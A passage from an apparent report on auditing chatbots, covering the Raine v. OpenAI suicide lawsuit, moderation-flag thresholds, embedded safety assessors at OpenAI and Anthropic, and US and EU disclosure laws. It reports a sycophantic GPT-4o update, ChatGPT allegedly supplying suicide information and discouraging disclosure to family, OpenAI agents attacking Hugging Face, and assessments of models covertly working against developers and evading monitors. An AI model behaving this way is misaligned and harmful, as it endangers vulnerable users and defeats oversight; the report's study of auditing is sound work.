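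OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. Kirgis and colleagues later found less sycophancy in GPT-5, which is consistent with better checks, but GPT-5 also differs from the earlier model in many other ways.

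### What incident databases count

Complaints are scattered and disappear quickly, so some organisations collect them. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and groups reports under the event they describe. One entry concerns a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, and its reports include OpenAI's own statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). Grouping prevents one widely covered death from looking like dozens. The number of reports under an incident reflects how much people wrote about it, not necessarily how serious it was.

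Counting incidents instead of reports creates a different problem, because incidents vary widely in size. A database could reasonably record the GPT-4o update, which reached a product with hundreds of millions of users, as one incident, just as it would a single person's death. If a database listed 40 chatbot incidents one year and 80 the next, chatbots might have become more dangerous, more people might be using them, or journalists might have become more interested.

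The descriptions in incident reports are more useful to an auditor than the total number of reports. An auditor can use a report of a chatbot encouraging a delusion to write the opening message of a scripted test conversation, or to add a category to a classifier that runs on chat logs. Those methods can then measure how often the behavior occurs.

### Reporting a flaw before publishing it

Researchers who find a security hole in software commonly practise coordinated disclosure. They tell the company privately, give it time to fix the hole, and then publish. Annamalai and colleagues did part of this by telling Anthropic about their attack on Clio.

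The practice of reporting security flaws does not transfer perfectly to chatbots. A security hole usually either exists or doesn't, and an engineer can confirm it in minutes. A chatbot may give a dangerous answer in only three of 20 attempts, so a useful flaw report needs the exact conversation, the product and date, the settings, and how many of the attempts failed. Without the failure rate, a provider that tries the prompt once and gets a good answer may wrongly conclude that the flaw is gone. The same flaw may also exist in several other chatbots whose makers never receive the report.

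Testers also take a legal risk, because automated audits may breach computer crime law or a provider's terms of service. A provider could reduce this risk by promising not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, known as a safe harbour. Good faith is hard to define because a researcher who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison sends the same messages as a poisoner. The promise therefore has to depend on facts outside the transcript, such as whether the tester reported the result promptly and kept dangerous answers private. A promise from one company also can't bind prosecutors or other companies.

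### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see how much danger he was in. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

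The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The number of flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for copyrighted text.

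If the figures are right, the choice of threshold mattered a great deal. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, and a system that acted only above 90% would have acted on 23. No threshold would have caught a photograph that Adam sent on the day he died, which the complaint says scored 0% for self-harm risk despite months of warning signs. A system that judged the whole history might have done better. The share of messages flagged each week may have risen much less than the number, because his use of ChatGPT also grew, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, according to the complaint.

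When the scores were produced also matters. The complaint presents them as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but it attributes the 0% score to the Moderation API, a tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. Someone who had the chat history could run it through that tool afterwards. Scores from the live product would mean that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger while Adam was alive, but scores calculated later would show only that the systems could have detected it. OpenAI's internal records should show when the scores were produced.

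The complaint also criticises the pre-release tests. It cites OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in one test and 73.5% in another. The complaint infers that the first test used single prompts and the second used conversations of several turns. The second test may have been harder in other ways. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

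OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts years before using it. In its public statement, OpenAI said the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats without enough context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The statement does not discuss the flagged messages.

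Both sides could be right about the numbers, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. An audit that counted only one of these would miss the other. The full transcripts would show both, along with the order in which they occurred, which the totals can't show.

The case has moved slowly. On 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined it with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned. *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, an undated announcement from Lanier Law Firm, which represents plaintiffs, later put the total at 19. In October 2026, Bernard and Hendrix reported four more private lawsuits whose backers expected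 them to join the combined cases.

A court case can produce evidence that researchers could not obtain, even before it is decided. In April 2026, a judge in San Francisco gave OpenAI about a week to give a man's chat logs to the lawyers of a woman who said he was stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. However, such evidence concerns one person and may stay with the lawyers or under seal.

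### What should happen after a flag

If the Raine complaint is accurate, the classifier worked well enough to detect a crisis, and the failure was in how the company used its output. A monitor used this way can produce statistics but doesn't protect the person whose messages it flags. Another lawsuit alleges a similar failure, with warnings that came from a person instead of a classifier. Tech Observer reports that Paul Hebert, who sued OpenAI in May 2026 over psychological harm, says the company did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025.

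Reviewing every flagged conversation would require a very large staff. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates imply that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each case took a reviewer ten minutes, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time staff, not counting false alarms. A provider could reserve human review for people whose flags are frequent, high-scoring or rising, and respond to the others automatically. It would need to combine scores over time, because the most alarming message may not have the highest score.

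The automatic response is also disputed. The Raines argue that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse such discussions with one that told the model never to change or quit the conversation. Refusing would have kept ChatGPT from giving dangerous information, but it might leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. A chatbot could instead withhold the information and keep steering the person towards help, but this depends on safeguards that keep working in long conversations.

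In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which include safety notifications to parents about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT. In February 2026, it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify. These measures help only if the family has set up the controls or the adult has named a contact, and a false alarm can reveal the topic of a private conversation to a parent or friend.

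Alerting the authorities is even more contentious. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI told a federal court in California that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats of violence. The case concerns one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canadian history (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A therapist can ask a patient what a remark meant. A chatbot provider has far more users than a therapist has patients and knows most of them only through text, although it may be the only one to have read the threat.

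## Who gets access, who may publish and what the law requires

A court can order a provider to hand over one person's conversations, but estimating how often a chatbot fails requires a sample drawn from all users' conversations, which only the provider can supply. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, and new laws require AI developers to disclose more, but little of this access or disclosure covers ordinary users' conversations.

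### The arguments over access

A provider's audit of its own chatbot is not independent. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 AI companies on eight voluntary commitments to the White House from 2023. The average was 54%, and OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that lost points broke a commitment or kept it without reporting it.

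External evaluation helps only if the evaluators can see enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited access, information and time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the finished model provides little information about the procedures and monitors around it, or about risks that arise while the company is still using the model internally.

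The first reason to limit access is to protect users. A log may contain a diagnosis, a confession or the name of a colleague who has never used the chatbot, and few people expect a visiting researcher to read it. Each extra copy of a log also gives thieves another target. The nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) protects companies' confidential material by letting its researchers view transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

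Providers also worry about trade secrets. Reuters reported that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The trade-secret objection is much stronger for a model's design than for conversation logs. A chat about a divorce reveals almost nothing about how the company built its model. A huge collection of replies could help a competitor train an imitation, but an auditor rarely needs to take the text off the provider's systems. Privacy is the serious objection to sharing logs, and an arrangement that protects users would answer most of it.

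The provider may not hold all the logs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a service that Anthropic designed with large banks lets business customers use their own cloud storage and encryption keys for the activity data used to detect misuse. An auditor of those conversations might need the customer's permission as well as Anthropic's.

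### Four kinds of access

| Arrangement | Who analyses the logs | What an outsider can check | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | The provider | Whether the figures are consistent with each other | The definition, sample, labels and decision to publish |
| Questions run on an auditor's behalf | The provider's software | How the answer changes with the question | The sample, the labels and which results to withhold |
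| Secure research room | The outsider, on locked-down computers | Individual conversations and the classifier's errors | Which records go into the room |
| Embedded assessor | The outsider, working alongside staff | Internal records, tools and staff accounts, within an agreed scope | The scope, and often redactions and staff contacts |

OpenAI has published its estimates of users in distress as totals, and Anthropic has a pilot in which it runs outside researchers' questions on its own logs. Techniques that hide individual conversations make both approaches safer, but neither approach lets an outsider read a flagged conversation to check whether the flag was right.

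Statistical offices have long used secure research rooms to let economists study confidential records. Researchers work on computers that they cannot copy data from, and somebody checks each table for personal details before it leaves the room.

Outsiders could correct a large error by reading a fairly small number of conversations. In the earlier example, only 900 of the 5,895 flagged conversations were real cases. If outsiders read 400 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, they would find about 61 real cases and could estimate, with 95% confidence, that the flags included roughly 700 to 1,100.

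Finding the cases the classifier missed is much harder. In the example, it missed 100 among 994,105 unflagged conversations, so a researcher would have to read about 10,000 to expect to find one. Sampling riskier conversations more heavily, as Pinterest does with images, would reduce the reading but not the intrusion on users' privacy, because researchers would be reading the most sensitive chats.

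### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". His promise followed the disclosure that the company's AI agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

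| Assessor | Task | Records named in the published terms | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, evaluation results, monitoring records and flagged behaviour | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that uses rewards | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to the agreed terms |
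| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, safety documents, and transcripts from training and test runs | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | The models' internal workings | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access from early December and a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. It covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce. Transluce's full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

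What an assessor may publish can depend on the company under assessment. According to terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from interviews with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report it only if it found independent evidence, such as records. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

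Critics say this falls far short of Altman's promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scopes and to the assessors' lack of access to employees' messages on Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that OpenAI would not have the final say over much of what a truly independent investigation covers. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

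OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. These arrangements are reasonable for a pilot, but OpenAI decides each time whether to grant the request.

The dispute with Apollo became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly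 identified a request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

Because no specific refusal has been named, outsiders can't tell who is right. But if Meinke's description is accurate, the scope was too narrow for the task. Evidence from one stage of training might show what that stage rewarded, but not whether models later tried to evade controls while OpenAI's staff were using them, which is one of the four things Apollo set out to examine.

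### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company cannot share all its safety information publicly, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees have company hardware, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

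Evaluators' rights fall into three tiers, and the METR team has the strongest. In the bottom tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the bottom tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

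Even narrow categories of redaction can cover the most important evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could publish its conclusion, but readers can't check much of the evidence for it.

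Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and let it in voluntarily. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. An earlier inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in supports his point. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents whose output was often incomplete or wrong.

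### Whether assessors can read users' conversations

Under the published terms, no assessor gets a sample of consumers' conversations. OpenAI says its initial assessments concern "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Transluce's transcripts come from training and evaluation runs, and METR's come from one training run. Apollo may see relevant training data, which could include some users' chats because OpenAI trains on conversations from people who allow it. But chats selected for training are not a random sample of users' conversations, so they can't be used to estimate how common a fault is.

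METR cannot see Anthropic's customer data, according to CNA's longer report and Clubic. *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a shorter Reuters story published by CNA, instead lists customer data among the subjects Anthropic can redact. In either account, METR's agreement does not provide for a published audit of users' conversations.

The assessors could still find faults that affect the public. If Transluce discovers that OpenAI's tests for deception miss an obvious kind of lie, a better test may protect users of the next model. But nobody would learn from this how often ChatGPT lies to users now. To measure that, an assessor would need to choose a random sample of conversations, read some of them in a secure room and publish the error rates.

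### Safety plans and incident reports in US law

A duty to publish a safety plan requires a company to disclose what it intends to do, but does not require anyone to measure how its chatbot treats people. Of the four state laws in the table, only SB 243 requires regular reporting of a figure from a chatbot's use.

| Law | What the company must do | Who receives the information | From |
|---|---|---|---|
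| California SB 243 | Publish its protocol for suicidal users; report that protocol and a yearly count of crisis referrals | The public; the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | January 2026; yearly reports from July 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
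| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an annual independent audit, alongside duties similar to those in California and New York | An independent auditor, for the audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This could include a general chatbot with memory, but it excludes a shop's assistant that handles only customer service. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot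 must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. This number is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 conversations with people in danger. If one detects 90% of them and the other 30%, their operators report 9,000 and 3,000 referrals, so the safer chatbot appears to have three times as many crises. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it does not require operators to report recall, false alarms or the total number of conversations, which readers would need to interpret the count.

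SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, these larger developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

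These duties cover few of the failures that most chatbot audits study. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk largely as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would not clearly qualify. One person's suicide after months of conversation probably would not either, unless the developer had also lost control of the model.

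New York's RAISE Act has a similar focus and a shorter deadline. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. To show what users experience, the audits would have to include samples of production traffic, not just compare a developer's procedures with its safety plan.

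### The EU AI Act

European law comes closer to requiring checks on models in use. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with a longer deadline for models already on the market. The Act classifies the most capable models as carrying "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce risks from their development or use, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

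Under the Act, serious incidents include those that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death or serious harm to their health. A single suicide linked to a chatbot could therefore qualify, although the provider and the regulator may disagree about the cause. The voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also calls for monitoring after release and access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code requires "appropriate" access without defining the term.

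The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers do not give academics or journalists a right to see conversation logs.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

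The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 40, a researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the provider is based. The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, which include serious harm to users' mental well-being. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Under rules in force since October 2025, regulators can require secure processing environments, which work like the research rooms described above.

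Researchers must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. A provider can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk, but the regulator decides whether to change it. By contrast, OpenAI decides how much Apollo and Transluce can see.

The same Act requires very large services to assess their systemic risks and pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. They must publish the audit report, with any confidential information removed. These duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a provider that its service has been designated as very large.

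OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold of 45 million. The duties apply only if the Commission makes a designation, which it was still considering in early 2026. The wording would matter to auditors because a designation limited to search might cover a question about voting deadlines that ChatGPT answers from the web, but leave out a long conversation about loneliness in which it never searches.
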